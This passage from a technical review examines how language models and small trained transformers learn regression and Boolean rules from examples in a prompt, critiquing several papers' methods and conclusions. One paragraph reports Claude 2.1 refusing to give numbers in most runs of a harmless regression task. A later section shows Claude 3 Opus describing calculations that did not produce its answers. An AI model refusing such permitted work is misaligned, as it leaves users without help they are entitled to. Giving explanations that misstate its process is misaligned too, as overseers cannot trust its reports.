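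Vacareanu and colleagues also measured how predictions improve as the number of examples grows. A model predicts the second output from one example, the third from two, and so on, and they add up the errors. They call this running total the cumulative regret, a term from online learning, the study of algorithms that receive their data one item at a time. Strictly, regret is the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Their data have no noise, so the true function has almost no loss, and if we take it as the best strategy, the regret nearly equals the total loss.

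How the total grows depends on how fast the error falls. If the error stays at 2, the total grows linearly and reaches 100 after 50 predictions. If the error falls as 2/√t, where t counts the predictions, the total grows roughly as √t and reaches about 25. If the error falls as 2/t, the total grows logarithmically and reaches 9.

For each model and dataset, they fitted a straight line, a square-root curve and a logarithmic curve to the total and kept the one with the highest R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. The logarithmic curve fitted Claude 3 Opus's total best on both linear tasks and the wavy line, and the square-root curve fitted it best on Friedman #2, Friedman #3 and another of the new functions. On Friedman #1, a straight line fitted best for every language model.

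They conclude from the flattening curves that the strongest models approach the quality of the best algorithm in hindsight. The evidence shows that the errors fall, but it does not establish this conclusion. As they acknowledge, a fit to a limited number of examples cannot show what happens in the long run. Each fit also uses the average of only three runs.

The labels are also too coarse to identify an algorithm. On a noiseless linear task, least squares has large errors for the first few examples and hardly any after that. Its total error climbs quickly and then goes almost flat. That curve isn't logarithmic, but it gets the logarithmic label because the logarithm is the closest of the three options. Claude 3 Opus gets the same label on these tasks, even if its errors fall in a different way. The nearest-neighbours method also gets this label on the wavy line.

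A longer-run test gave GPT-4 between 20 and 500 examples, with 20 repetitions for each number. Its predictions kept improving up to 500 examples. Across five functions and all dataset sizes, GPT-4 beat random forest in 92% of cases, gradient boosting in 51% and the extended linear regression in 40%. On Friedman #2, the extended linear regression was much more accurate with few examples, but GPT-4 gradually caught up as the number increased. This experiment is better evidence of learning from the prompt than the fitted curves are, because it compares actual errors over a wide range of dataset sizes.

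### Contamination and rounding

The results on the five new functions are the best evidence against the concern that the models relied on having seen the Friedman formulas in training. If they had relied on this, they should have done much worse on unpublished formulas, but Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet had the best average ranks on the new functions.

Vacareanu and colleagues ran two further, weaker checks. In one, they added the dataset's name to the prompt, since the name might help a model recall memorised data. GPT-4's error on Friedman #1 was 2.82 with the name and 2.80 without, and none of the differences across three models and three functions was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. However, a model could still recognise a familiar formula from the numbers alone. In the other check, they tested Falcon 40B, a model with public training data. It beat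 the crude rules, and on the one-variable linear task it also beat gradient boosting and random forest. This shows that the ability is not confined to models with secret training data, but they do not report searching Falcon's data for regression examples.

Friedman #2 and #3 were rerun with GPT-4 and five decimals to test whether rounding had helped the language models, and GPT-4 still ranked near the top. The linear tasks were not rerun, although rounding matters more for interpreting those results because it limits how small any method's error can be. With five decimals, that limit would be about a thousand times lower, and a small difference between Claude 3 Opus and least squares might have become visible.

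Some models also refused to answer. Claude 2.1 gave no valid number in 71% of runs on the one-variable task, usually because it objected to giving numerical estimates without context. Vacareanu and colleagues excluded invalid answers. This hardly affects the main results, where such answers were rare, but training a model to be a careful assistant can change its apparent skill at regression.

### Explanations and written reasoning

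When it was not instructed to output only a number, Claude 3 Opus often explained how it had arrived at its prediction. Vacareanu and colleagues examined four of these explanations, one of which is sound. On the one-variable linear task, Claude 3 Opus divided outputs by inputs, got about 39.8 each time, and multiplied the new input by that. This is the shortcut described above, although it is nearly equivalent to least squares on this task.

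On Friedman #2, the model wrote that it was fitting a linear regression. It listed means, variances and covariances, some of them badly wrong, and ended with a formula whose value it gave as 436.60, close to the true output of 434.54. When Vacareanu and colleagues evaluated the formula, they got 4070.70, so the accurate prediction can't have come from the written calculation.

On the wavy line, Claude 3 Opus did worse when it wrote out its method. It again proposed a linear fit, got the coefficients wrong and predicted 40.69, when the true output was 30.86. Asked for the number alone, it answered 30.91. The correct least-squares line would have given about 33.3, so the direct answer did not come from fitting a straight line to all the data. In the last case, the model said it was averaging the two nearest neighbours, but it picked example 54 when the list had only 50 examples.

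These examples show that the same model can reach its answer by different methods depending on whether it writes anything down, but four examples are too few to estimate how often this happens.

A larger study, *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found a similar split on other tasks. It tested 16 language models on nine benchmarks that require working out a rule from examples. None is a regression task, but one has rules that turn one list of numbers into another. Direct answers were right more often than answers after written reasoning, by about 5 percentage points on average. On the two benchmarks where the study varied the number of examples, the gap grew with more examples.

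Zheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' difficulty in stating the rule, since the models were better at applying a correct rule than at finding one. On a benchmark with an invented command language, models that reasoned in writing answered correctly in 16.65% of cases but both stated and applied the rule correctly in only 5.32%, so much of their success must have come from something other than the stated rule. Distance from the examples also reduced accuracy, which generally fell when the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering.

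Direct answers are therefore more relevant to the comparison with toy learners. If a language model reasons first, its answer mixes whatever it does in one pass with a written procedure that it may carry out badly.

### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those in the 2024 benchmark, but there appears to be no published repeat of it with models from 2025 or 2026, with or without written reasoning. Some recent work overlaps with it. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) compares TinyLlama, a language model with only 1.1 billion parameters, with one step of gradient descent on synthetic linear regression. Akata and colleagues study models' priors using purely numeric prompts with up to 49 examples and one to four input variables.

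*Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a repeat. It tested GPT-5 with and without extended thinking, o3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. One of its datasets is a synthetic Friedman function with ten input variables, probably Friedman #1 with five irrelevant variables added. The paper reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean and negative for anything worse. GPT-5 scored 0.11 without extended thinking and 0.19 with it, GPT-4o scored 0.02, and o3 scored −0.27.

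These results are poor, with larger errors than those of the older models in the 2024 benchmark. GPT-5's mean absolute error was 3.24, compared with 2.00 for Claude 3 Opus and 2.80 for GPT-4 on Friedman #1. But the extra variables make the task harder, and the prompts were different, so the larger errors don't mean that language models have got worse at regression.

Pavlidis and colleagues report exactly the same scores for the standard algorithms on another dataset, Servo, as on the Friedman data, so we can't compare the language models with those algorithms there. They also list no regression results for Gemini 2.5 Flash because the prompts exceeded its context length, which is odd for a dataset as small as Servo (167 rows).

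On Servo, which describes motor configurations, GPT-5 scored −0.21 without extended thinking and 0.89 with it, while linear regression scored 0.64. The prompt included feature names, so knowledge about motors may have helped.

*Variable names provide priors* has more reliable evidence on recent models, though on real data. It compares five of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with standard algorithms on 20 scientific datasets. In one condition the prompts contain only numbers, with no feature names and a generic label for the output. With five or ten examples, the language models were about as accurate as the best standard methods. From 25 examples on, they fell behind TabPFN. (With meaningful names, they did considerably better when examples were scarce.)

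TabPFN resembles a toy learner in that it is a transformer trained on synthetic tables drawn from a chosen prior, and it predicts the outputs for a new dataset in a single pass. Given the same numbers, it made better use of additional examples than far larger models trained on text. The two kinds of model therefore behave differently, but we can't tell from this whether the language models use a different algorithm or a less accurate version of the same one. The true function behind a real dataset is also unknown, which makes it harder to work out what an ideal predictor would have answered.

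The same study found that extended reasoning didn't substantially improve accuracy with five examples, whereas the gain on Servo was large. The two results come from different models, prompts and numbers of examples, so they don't settle whether reasoning helps with numeric regression. To find out, someone would have to run current models on synthetic functions with and without extended reasoning, using the same examples, and compare their predictions with those of least squares and ridge regression on each query.

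## Boolean functions and other classification rules

A Boolean function returns a single bit, so an answer is either right or wrong, whereas a regression answer can be slightly wrong and rounding can hide small differences between methods. Researchers can also choose Boolean tasks on which the nearest-neighbour rule and a learner that knows the function class give opposite answers.

### Conjunctions, majorities and parities

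Most of the experiments use three function classes. A conjunction returns 1 when every bit in a chosen subset has its required value, 0 or 1. A majority function returns 1 when more than half of the bits in a chosen subset are 1. A parity function returns 1 when an odd number of the bits in a chosen subset are 1.

Suppose a prompt gives the examples 1100 → 1, 1111 → 1 and 0011 → 0, and the query 0100. For bit strings, the distance between two inputs is the number of bits in which they differ. The query differs from 1100 in one bit and from each of the other two examples in three, so the nearest-neighbour rule gives it the same output as 1100, which is 1.

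A standard algorithm for learning conjunctions outputs 0 for 0100. It starts with all eight possible conditions on four bits and crosses out every condition that an example with output 1 violates. After 1100, the remaining conditions require the first two bits to be 1 and the last two to be 0. The example 1111 then eliminates the conditions on the last two bits. The remaining rule, "x₁ and x₂ are both 1", correctly gives 0 for 0011 and also gives 0 for 0100.

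Three examples do not determine the answer, even for a learner that knows the function is a conjunction. The rules "x₁ is 1" and "x₂ is 1" also fit the examples, and "x₂ is 1" gives 1 at the query. A learner that weights the three candidates equally would answer 0 with two-thirds confidence. If the function is a parity, four candidates fit the examples, of which two give 0 at the query and two give 1.

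Parity is especially hard for the nearest-neighbour rule. When parity is taken over all the bits, changing any single bit changes the output, so the rule is right only when the nearest example differs from the query in an even number of bits. If a prompt listed every input except the query, the nearest examples would all be one bit away, and the rule would always be wrong. With a small random sample of long inputs, odd and even distances are about equally common, so the rule is right about half the time.

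### What toy learners can and cannot learn

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained toy learners on a range of Boolean function classes, with a separate model for each class. They compared these models with the nearest-neighbour rule, always giving the same answer, and a small neural network trained from scratch by gradient descent on a single task's examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of sequences of 70 to 140 points.

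| Function class | Same answer always | Nearest neighbour | Small network | Toy learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, 28 bits | 69.9 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Three conjunctions joined by "or", 28 bits | 55.6 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Majority, 28 bits | 55.5 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 10 | 50.6 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
| Parity of any subset of 20 bits | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

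A conjunction with many conditions is almost never true of a random input, so always answering 0 would be right more than 99% of the time. The researchers therefore changed some of the inputs for conjunctions so that at least 30% of the examples had output 1.

On these data, toy learners needed about as many examples to learn conjunctions as the known algorithms do. They could not have memorised the functions, because 28 bits allow more than 22 trillion conjunctions and a training run of 20,000 steps covers about 1.3 million of them. They also handled test functions with twice as many conditions as those in training, though accuracy fell for conjunctions of more than about 80% of the bits.

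The toy learners learned nothing useful on parity, even though they had enough examples to solve it. Each example shows whether the sum of the relevant bits is odd or even, which is a linear equation modulo 2. With 20 bits there are 20 unknowns, and 139 examples are more than enough for Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that this method is sequential, which may make it hard for a transformer to carry out in one pass. They also found that the training signal shrank to almost nothing after a few steps, but they leave the cause open.

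How much the functions in a class resemble one another was a better predictor of failure than the size of the class. There are only about a million parity functions on 20 bits, far fewer than there are conjunctions on 28, so class size does not explain the failure either. Two random conjunctions give the same output on most inputs, whereas two different parity functions agree on exactly half of them. A learner whose parity rule is missing only one bit therefore can't tell from its accuracy that it is close.

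Transformers can learn parity in some cases. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) tested the second version of TabPFN, the transformer trained on synthetic tables, on the parity of all the bits in an input. With 10 bits and 127 examples, about 12% of all possible inputs, it was right more than 99% of the time. This problem is easier than the one above because the answer depends only on how many bits are 1, and the learner doesn't have to find out which bits matter.

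Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained other kinds of networks on the same tasks. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step, and Hyena, a newer design built on long convolutions, both matched the transformer's 100% accuracy on conjunctions at the end of the sequence. Neither uses attention, so an explanation of the transformer's success that relies on attention can't apply to them.

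### Two ways to learn the same class

A conjunction is much easier to identify if someone chooses the examples well. For "x₁ and x₂ are both 1" on four bits, the sequence 1100 → 1, 1111 → 1, 0100 → 0, 1000 → 0 is enough to identify the rule. The first two examples show that the last two bits don't matter, and the other two show that x₁ and x₂ must both be 1. This is called a teaching sequence, and a conjunction with k conditions takes k + 2 examples.

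Bhattamishra and colleagues trained one toy learner on random examples and another on sequences that began with a teaching sequence. The learner trained on random examples worked on both kinds of sequence, but needed more examples than the teaching sequence provides. The other predicted perfectly as soon as the teaching sequence ended, but did badly when the test examples were random. A third, trained on an equal mixture, did nearly as well on each kind as the learner trained only on that kind.

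They conclude that a transformer can learn two algorithms for one task and choose between them based on the examples. Their evidence is accuracy curves, which would look the same if the third toy learner had learned a single rule that takes into account how the examples were chosen. Either way, the result complicates any comparison with language models, because toy learners trained on the same function class behave differently when their training example sequences differ.

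Toy learners trained on the teaching sequences also reached perfect accuracy on parities of a few bits, though they had stayed at chance with random examples.

### GPT-2 with new input and output layers

To connect these results with pretrained models, Bhattamishra and colleagues first tested GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the toy learners' input format. They froze the model's weights and trained only two small networks that they added to it. One replaced the token embeddings and turned a whole bit string into one vector, and the other turned the model's final vector into a 0 or a 1. As a control, they did the same with a network of the same architecture whose frozen weights were random.

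On conjunctions, the frozen GPT-2 did somewhat better than the nearest-neighbour rule and much better than the control. It fell far short of the near-perfect accuracy of the toy learners, whose weights were all trainable.

GPT-2's accuracy was close to that of the nearest-neighbour rule, so a further experiment tested whether it could carry out this rule. The first 20 of 100 inputs had random labels, and each later input had the label of its nearest neighbour among the inputs before it. The frozen GPT-2 was almost always right on the last 80 labels, while the control was barely better than chance.

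They then examined the network's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For each head, they measured how much of its attention went to the label of the nearest neighbour when the model had to predict a new label. They called a head a nearest-neighbour head if this share averaged above one half, and they found eight to ten in every run. They compared these heads to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what came next.

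Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that GPT-2 must have acquired this mechanism in pretraining, since its weights were frozen. The control supports them, because training the same outer layers around random weights achieved little. But the input layer was trained on this task, and it may have learned to arrange the vectors so that heads that normally match similar words matched similar bit strings instead. The researchers also found the heads on a task where copying the nearest label is always correct, and they did not test whether the same heads produce the predictions on conjunctions.

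GPT-2's performance also depended heavily on the input format. It failed on conjunctions and majorities with as few as five bits when the examples were given as an ordinary text prompt, even though its heads had been useful behind a trained input layer.

### Prompted models on the same tasks

In the other experiment with pretrained models, Bhattamishra and colleagues wrote the examples as text and left the models unchanged. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B on conjunctions, majorities and parities of 5, 7 and 15 bits. The prompts contained up to 50 examples for the shorter inputs and up to 100 for 15 bits. They used 100 functions from each class with the OpenAI models and 1,000 with LLaMA-2.

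With up to 7 bits, all three models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule on conjunctions and majorities. At 15 bits, GPT-4 did best and slightly beat the rule. LLaMA-2-70B performed much like GPT-3.5-Turbo, and smaller LLaMA-2 models did gradually worse.

The short inputs are a weak test, however. There are only 32 five-bit strings, so a list of 50 must contain repeats. If the inputs are uniformly random, the last query has already appeared, with its answer, in about 79% of the 5-bit prompts and 32% of the 7-bit ones. A model can answer those queries by finding the earlier copy, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. At 15 bits the chance of a repeat is below 1%, so those results are better evidence of how the models generalise.

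The prompted language models' accuracy follows a different pattern from the toy learners'. On 28-bit conjunctions, the toy learner scored 100% and the nearest-neighbour rule 81%, but on the parity of two bits out of ten, the toy learner scored 54% and the rule 82%. The language models were closer to the nearest-neighbour rule on conjunctions, and Bhattamishra and colleagues describe them as comparable to it on parities of a few bits, where they also did better than chance. This experiment therefore provides no evidence that language models and the toy learners share a mechanism.

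The gap probably exists partly because only the toy learner knows the function class in advance. A language model could use a similar procedure but need more examples because its prior is much broader. Bhattamishra and colleagues say they have no evidence that the models use the nearest-neighbour rule, gradient descent or any other specific algorithm.

### What the number of possible functions proves

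Bhattamishra and colleagues claim that the models learn from the examples in the prompt, and support this by counting the possible functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which uses Boolean functions to study how networks generalise, gives the formula. An input of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and a function can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions. For 7 bits, this is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is more functions than any model could have seen examples of in pretraining.

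This rules out a model having memorised the labels for every possible function, but the model could still be recognising a familiar kind of rule. Only 3⁷ = 2,187 of the functions on 7 bits are conjunctions, since each bit can be required to be 1, required to be 0, or ignored. Under the paper's definition, there are only 2⁷ = 128 majority functions. If the prompts used the same sampling method as the main experiments, about 65% of the conjunctions had at most two conditions. Rules as simple as "the first bit is 1 and the fourth is 0" are presumably common in the computer code that language models train on.

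A learner that considered all 2¹²⁸ functions equally likely couldn't generalise, because half of the functions that fit the examples it had seen would give 1 at a new input and half would give 0. So a language model that does better than chance on new inputs must favour some functions over others before it sees the prompt. A standard result in learning theory is that the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Identifying one of 2¹²⁸ functions takes 128 bits, but identifying one of 2,187 takes about 11.

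The models may therefore be doing something between learning a new function and looking one up. They have to use the examples to find the right rule, but they may be choosing it from a fairly short list of simple rules that pretraining made likely.

### Do language models prefer simple rules?

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tests whether language models learn simpler rules more easily. Each prompt uses examples to define an invented word, "bnik". In one example, a person who has 10 of 15 apples has "bnik" of the apples. The hidden rule might be "more than 5" or "between 5 and 10". The paper measures a rule's complexity as the number of operators in its shortest formula, so "more than 5" scores 1 and "between 5 and 10" scores 3.

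Each prompt had ten examples that satisfied the rule and ten that didn't. As the rule's complexity rose from 1 to 5, Qwen2-72B's average accuracy fell from 90% to 74%, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 83% to 66%. All four models tested showed the same trend, although for Qwen2-72B it narrowly missed statistical significance. The study used only one prompt template.

Models may be less accurate on complex rules because they prefer simple ones, but complex rules are also harder to apply. A model might find the correct rule and then make a mistake in applying it. A more direct test of the preference would be to give a model examples that fit both a simple rule and a complex one and see which rule it follows.

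*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of this kind on GPT-4, using 50 prompts and inputs of 5 to 7 bits. The simple rule copied the first bit, and the complex rule took the majority of three randomly chosen bits. In the first type of prompt, both rules fit every example but gave different answers to the query. GPT-4's answers generally matched the simple rule.

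A preference for simplicity could explain this result, but a vote among nearby examples would often give the same answers. In the 5-bit case above, if the prompt contains every input on which the two rules agree, then for three quarters of the possible queries, two of the three examples at distance one have the label that the simple rule predicts. A majority vote among the nearest examples would therefore match the simple rule 75% of the time without representing either rule. To rule out such a vote, GPT-4's answers would have to match the first bit clearly more than 75% of the time. The experiment also always used the first bit for the simple rule, and that bit may be easy to copy because of its position.

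Deora and colleagues used a second type of prompt to check that GPT-4 could learn the majority rule when the simple rule, copying the first bit, failed. On these prompts, GPT-4 agreed more with the majority rule. But as the paper describes these prompts, the two rules disagree on every example, so every label, including the correct answer to the query, is the opposite of the first bit. A model could answer correctly by flipping the first bit, without working out the majority.

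Their experiments with toy learners are more informative about the source of such a preference. They trained transformers on a mixture of linear functions, some using all the input variables and others only the first half. At test time, they gave the transformers examples of the simpler kind, few enough that a function of all the variables would also fit perfectly. The transformers' predictions were closer to those of least squares on the first half of the variables than to those of least squares on all of them.

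Bayes' rule explains this choice. A larger class can produce many more patterns of data, so each one has a lower probability under that class, and a simple pattern is therefore evidence for the smaller class. The preference depends on training with both kinds of task, since transformers trained only on the complex kind did not show it. Experimenters can therefore trace the preference to the training mixture in toy models, but not in GPT-4.

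### Thousands of examples

Prompts with 50 or 100 examples may understate what a language model can learn. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples. In one test, each input was a list of 16, 32 or 64 numbers, and a random linear boundary divided the inputs into two classes. With many examples, Gemini did much better than chance and was nearly as accurate as a nearest-neighbour method. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that in-context learning can carry out a nearest-neighbour search, but similar accuracy alone can't establish that.

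They also tested parity, but in a different form from the task on which toy learners failed. Given a string of 20 bits, the model had to report the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on to the end. For the shorter input 1101, the correct output is odd, even, even, odd. Accuracy kept improving as the number of examples rose to 8,192. The model was more accurate than a transformer about the size of GPT-2 Medium that they trained from scratch on 20 times as many examples.

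Writing out the running parity makes the problem much easier because, at each step, the model only has to combine the parity so far with the next bit, instead of taking in all 20 bits at once. The function is also well known and the same in every prompt, so unlike the toy learners, the model doesn't have to discover which bits matter.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports the first point with theory. It derives a much better guarantee on the final error for transformers trained on the intermediate steps of parity than for those trained only on inputs and final answers. The result concerns training, not prompting, but the same reasoning suggests why a language model might compute parity correctly when it writes out the steps and fail when it answers in a single pass.

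### Answering directly and proposing a program

A model can also write the rule as a program. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with direct answers. Its tasks include computing several kinds of parity, recognising palindromes and finding a fixed pattern in a string, mostly with 100-bit inputs.

For the direct answers, the model saw 200 labelled examples and one new input, and had to predict the new input's label. For the program approach, the model saw 100 examples and proposed up to five Python functions that might explain them. The researchers ran each function on another 100 examples, kept the one with the fewest errors, and measured its accuracy on 10,000 new inputs. They tested GPT-5-Thinking in both conditions, with and without tools that let it run code while working on the problem. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

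| Task, 100 bits | Direct answer | Direct answer, tools | Program | Program, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 82 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of the first 50 bits | 66 | 88 | 51 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 unknown bits | 47 | 79 | 50 | 100 |
| Palindromes | 79 | 91 | 50 | 100 |
| Fixed pattern | 55 | 51 | 78 | 100 |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 44 | 46 | 50 | 50 |

Programs with tools solved every task in the table except the last, SHA-256. Failure there was expected, because SHA-256 is a cryptographic function whose output looks random. The direct scores each come from about 100 test inputs and have a margin of error of several points, so 44 and 47 are indistinguishable from chance.

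Singhal and colleagues conclude that a label is the wrong kind of output to ask for. Their results without tools only partly support this. When GPT-5-Thinking couldn't run code, it did worse proposing a program than answering directly on palindromes and on the parity of the first 50 bits. The program method also had five attempts and a separate set of examples for choosing among them, an advantage that direct answers lacked. Tools seem to matter at least as much as the form of the answer, and Singhal and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's ability to test and revise its ideas.

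The scores for direct answers with tools are also hard to interpret as the accuracy of a single method. The average of 79% on the parity of ten unknown bits could result from finding the exact rule for 58% of the queries and guessing on the rest, or from always finding an approximate rule.

DeepSeek-Coder-33B shows the difference between the two routes more clearly. Without any tools, it wrote a program for the parity of all 100 bits that was right on every test input. When it had to give the label directly, it scored 43%, no better than chance. It could produce the rule when given the examples but evidently could not apply it to a long input in its direct answers. Its programs for most of the other tasks were also at chance, so it may have guessed parity because it is a well-known function.

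The method relies partly on the language model guessing well-known functions. Ten characters of program text allow about 10²¹ strings, which is too many to try. The model narrows the search because it mostly generates short, recognisable programs. If 30% of the programs it generates for a task are correct, five independent attempts include a correct one 83% of the time. The model's bias toward such programs serves as a prior, and the method then uses separate examples to choose which program to keep.

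Singhal and colleagues published the steps that GPT-5-Thinking took on one task, which was to distinguish prime from composite 100-digit numbers using only labelled examples. The model first tried rules about individual digits and digit sums, which failed. It then tried rules about remainders after division, which fitted better, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for primality, which matched every label. The model already knew this algorithm and used the examples to recognise that it applied, rather than deriving it from them.

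A model could match any Boolean baseline's answers by writing code, just as it could solve a regression task by writing out equations. It could run Gaussian elimination to find a parity over unknown bits. It could also write a few lines of code that find the closest example and copy its label, which would match the nearest-neighbour rule on every query even if the network had no attention heads like those in GPT-2.

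## Comparisons with Bayes-optimal prediction

When a language model does badly on a benchmark formula, we can't tell how much better any predictor could have done. If a program draws each function from a known distribution, no predictor can beat the Bayes-optimal prediction on average. For linear functions with Gaussian weights and noise, ridge regression gives that prediction. For curves with no fixed form, researchers usually use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Their best prediction also has an exact formula.

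### Gaussian-process prediction

A Gaussian process has a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. If the function has mean zero and the noise has variance σ², the best prediction at a query is:

k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

Here K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples, k* lists the kernel values between the query and each example, and y lists the outputs. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the example outputs. The remaining variance of the function at the query x is:

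k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

This variance shrinks as more examples fall near the query. Ridge regression is the special case in which the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs times the variance of the weights.

Two kernels matter most here. For inputs a distance δ apart, and a function with variance s², they are:

- **Matérn 1/2:** s² exp(−δ/ℓ)
- **Squared exponential:** s² exp(−δ²/2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still have related outputs. With s² = 1 and ℓ = 8, outputs at inputs one unit apart typically differ by 0.48 under the Matérn 1/2 kernel and by 0.12 under the squared exponential. At a tenth of that distance, the typical differences are 0.16 and 0.012. A squared-exponential function therefore looks like a straight line up close, while a Matérn 1/2 function stays jagged however far one zooms in.

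The two kernels give different predictions from the same data. Suppose the noiseless examples are 0 → 0.5 and 2 → 1, the query is 4, and ℓ = 8. The squared exponential kernel continues the upward trend and predicts 1.41. The Matérn 1/2 kernel gives the first example no weight and predicts 0.78, partway from 1 back to the mean of zero.

### Learning curves and their two references

Akata and colleagues drew functions from both kernels with length scales of 1 and 8, using 200 functions for each kernel and each number of input variables from one to four. Inputs were random numbers between 0 and 29. They gave the examples to Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with weights compressed to 4 bits, and asked for a single number. The resulting learning curve shows the mean absolute error after 0 to 49 examples.

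They compared these curves with the error of Gaussian-process regression on the same data, which is a practical lower bound. They also compared them with the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule, which is an upper bound for a model that only copies the closest example.

The models' errors were well below the nearest-neighbour reference and generally approached the Gaussian-process one as the models saw more examples. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model did not improve significantly further. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models can fit complex functions and are not simply recalling earlier outputs.

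How much we can learn from the curves depends on the scale of the outputs. The paper gives a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise, but other details suggest larger outputs. It describes an error of 10 as ten times the range of possible outputs, whereas with these variances about 95% of outputs would lie between −0.09 and 0.09. The expected absolute errors below follow from the Gaussian distribution, with a noise variance of 0.001 in both columns.

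| Predictor | Function variance 0.001 | Function variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the function | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Always zero | 0.036 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbour, example almost at the query | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour, unrelated example | 0.050 | 1.13 |

With the stated variances, the nearest-neighbour rule cannot beat a predictor that always answers zero, because copying the noise in the neighbour's output adds as much error as ignoring the function. A model's error could therefore stay below the supposed upper bound at every point of the curve even if all the model learned from the examples was that outputs are near zero. If the functions had a variance of 1, beating the nearest-neighbour rule would be a real achievement.

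The stated variances would also explain why Akata and colleagues found no noticeable difference in error between functions of one variable and functions of four. Even the best predictor should do worse in four dimensions, because 49 random inputs leave most of the space empty. But if the possible errors only run from 0.025 to 0.036, any difference would be small.

The other models tested did worse in the same comparison. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter one occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour reference. The Gemma models did better, and the Mistral models did very poorly.

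### How a model can beat a lower bound

For functions with a short length scale, the Qwen models had lower errors than Gaussian-process regression after seeing only a few examples. A small gap could be due to chance in which functions were sampled, but since no predictor can consistently beat the Bayes-optimal prediction, a consistent gap would mean that the Gaussian-process reference was not optimal.

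Akata and colleagues say the reference was trained on the same data as the language models. If this training included estimating the kernel's settings from a handful of noisy points, the estimates would often be poor. The best prediction would be easier to find, because when the length scale is 1 and a few examples are scattered between 0 and 29, most queries have no related example nearby and the right answer is close to zero. A language model that gives a typical output here would predict better than a badly tuned Gaussian process, without using any information about kernels.

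### Which kernel fits the answers

Akata and colleagues also tried to infer each model's prior over functions. For each candidate kernel, they calculated the average log-likelihood of the model's answers under the distribution that a Gaussian process with that kernel would predict from the same examples. They took the kernel with the highest average as an estimate of the model's prior. For functions of one variable, the answers were most likely under Matérn 1/2 and least likely under the squared exponential, whichever kernel had generated the data.

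This method has a flaw, which they call variance inflation. A rough kernel leaves more uncertainty between the examples, so its predicted distribution is wider and penalises a miss less. Suppose a smooth kernel predicts with a standard deviation of 0.04 and a rough kernel with one of 0.3, and the model's answer misses both means by the same amount:

| Miss | Log-likelihood, smooth | Log-likelihood, rough |
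|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | −10.2 | 0.1 |

The smooth kernel scores better when the model's answer is very accurate, but a few larger misses outweigh many good answers. A model with a smooth prior and somewhat noisy answers would therefore appear to have a rough prior.

When Akata and colleagues scored a squared-exponential process in the same way, its predictions for functions from its own kernel were also much more likely under Matérn 1/2. Matérn 1/2's wider distributions can't be the only reason. If the same squared-exponential process had made and scored the predictions, each prediction would have equaled the mean of the scoring distribution, and the narrower squared-exponential distribution would have given it a higher likelihood. The predicting and scoring processes must therefore have had different settings, such as length scale or variance. The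 scoring kernels did have a variance of 1, a thousand times the stated variance of the functions.

The reported averages also point to a mismatch. For the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, the average log-likelihood under the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8 is −6,390 per answer. With a noise variance of 0.001, an average that low requires a root-mean-square error of at least 3.6, about 80 times the standard deviation that the stated variances imply for the outputs. Either a few extreme answers dominate the average or the outputs were much larger than those variances imply.

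Akata and colleagues tried a correction that treats each answer as the process's prediction plus extra noise. They estimated one noise level for all kernels together. This correction reduces the advantage of wide distributions. With it, smoother kernels fitted the answers better on some data. Within the squared-exponential family, short length scales still fitted better than long ones, so some preference for quickly varying functions may remain.

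With more input variables, the ranking changed even without the correction. A kernel of intermediate smoothness fitted best for two variables, and the squared exponential fitted best for three and four. Akata and colleagues take this to mean that the model's prior adapts to the dimension, but I think the width of the kernels' predictive distributions is a more likely explanation. In four dimensions, distant examples barely affect a rough kernel's predictions, so its predicted variance stays near 1 and an answer near zero gets a log-likelihood of about −0.92. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers averaged −0.88 under Matérn 1/2 and −0.75 under the squared exponential. The squared exponential's distribution is a little narrower, so it gives answers near its centre a higher density.

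### Training the models on smooth functions

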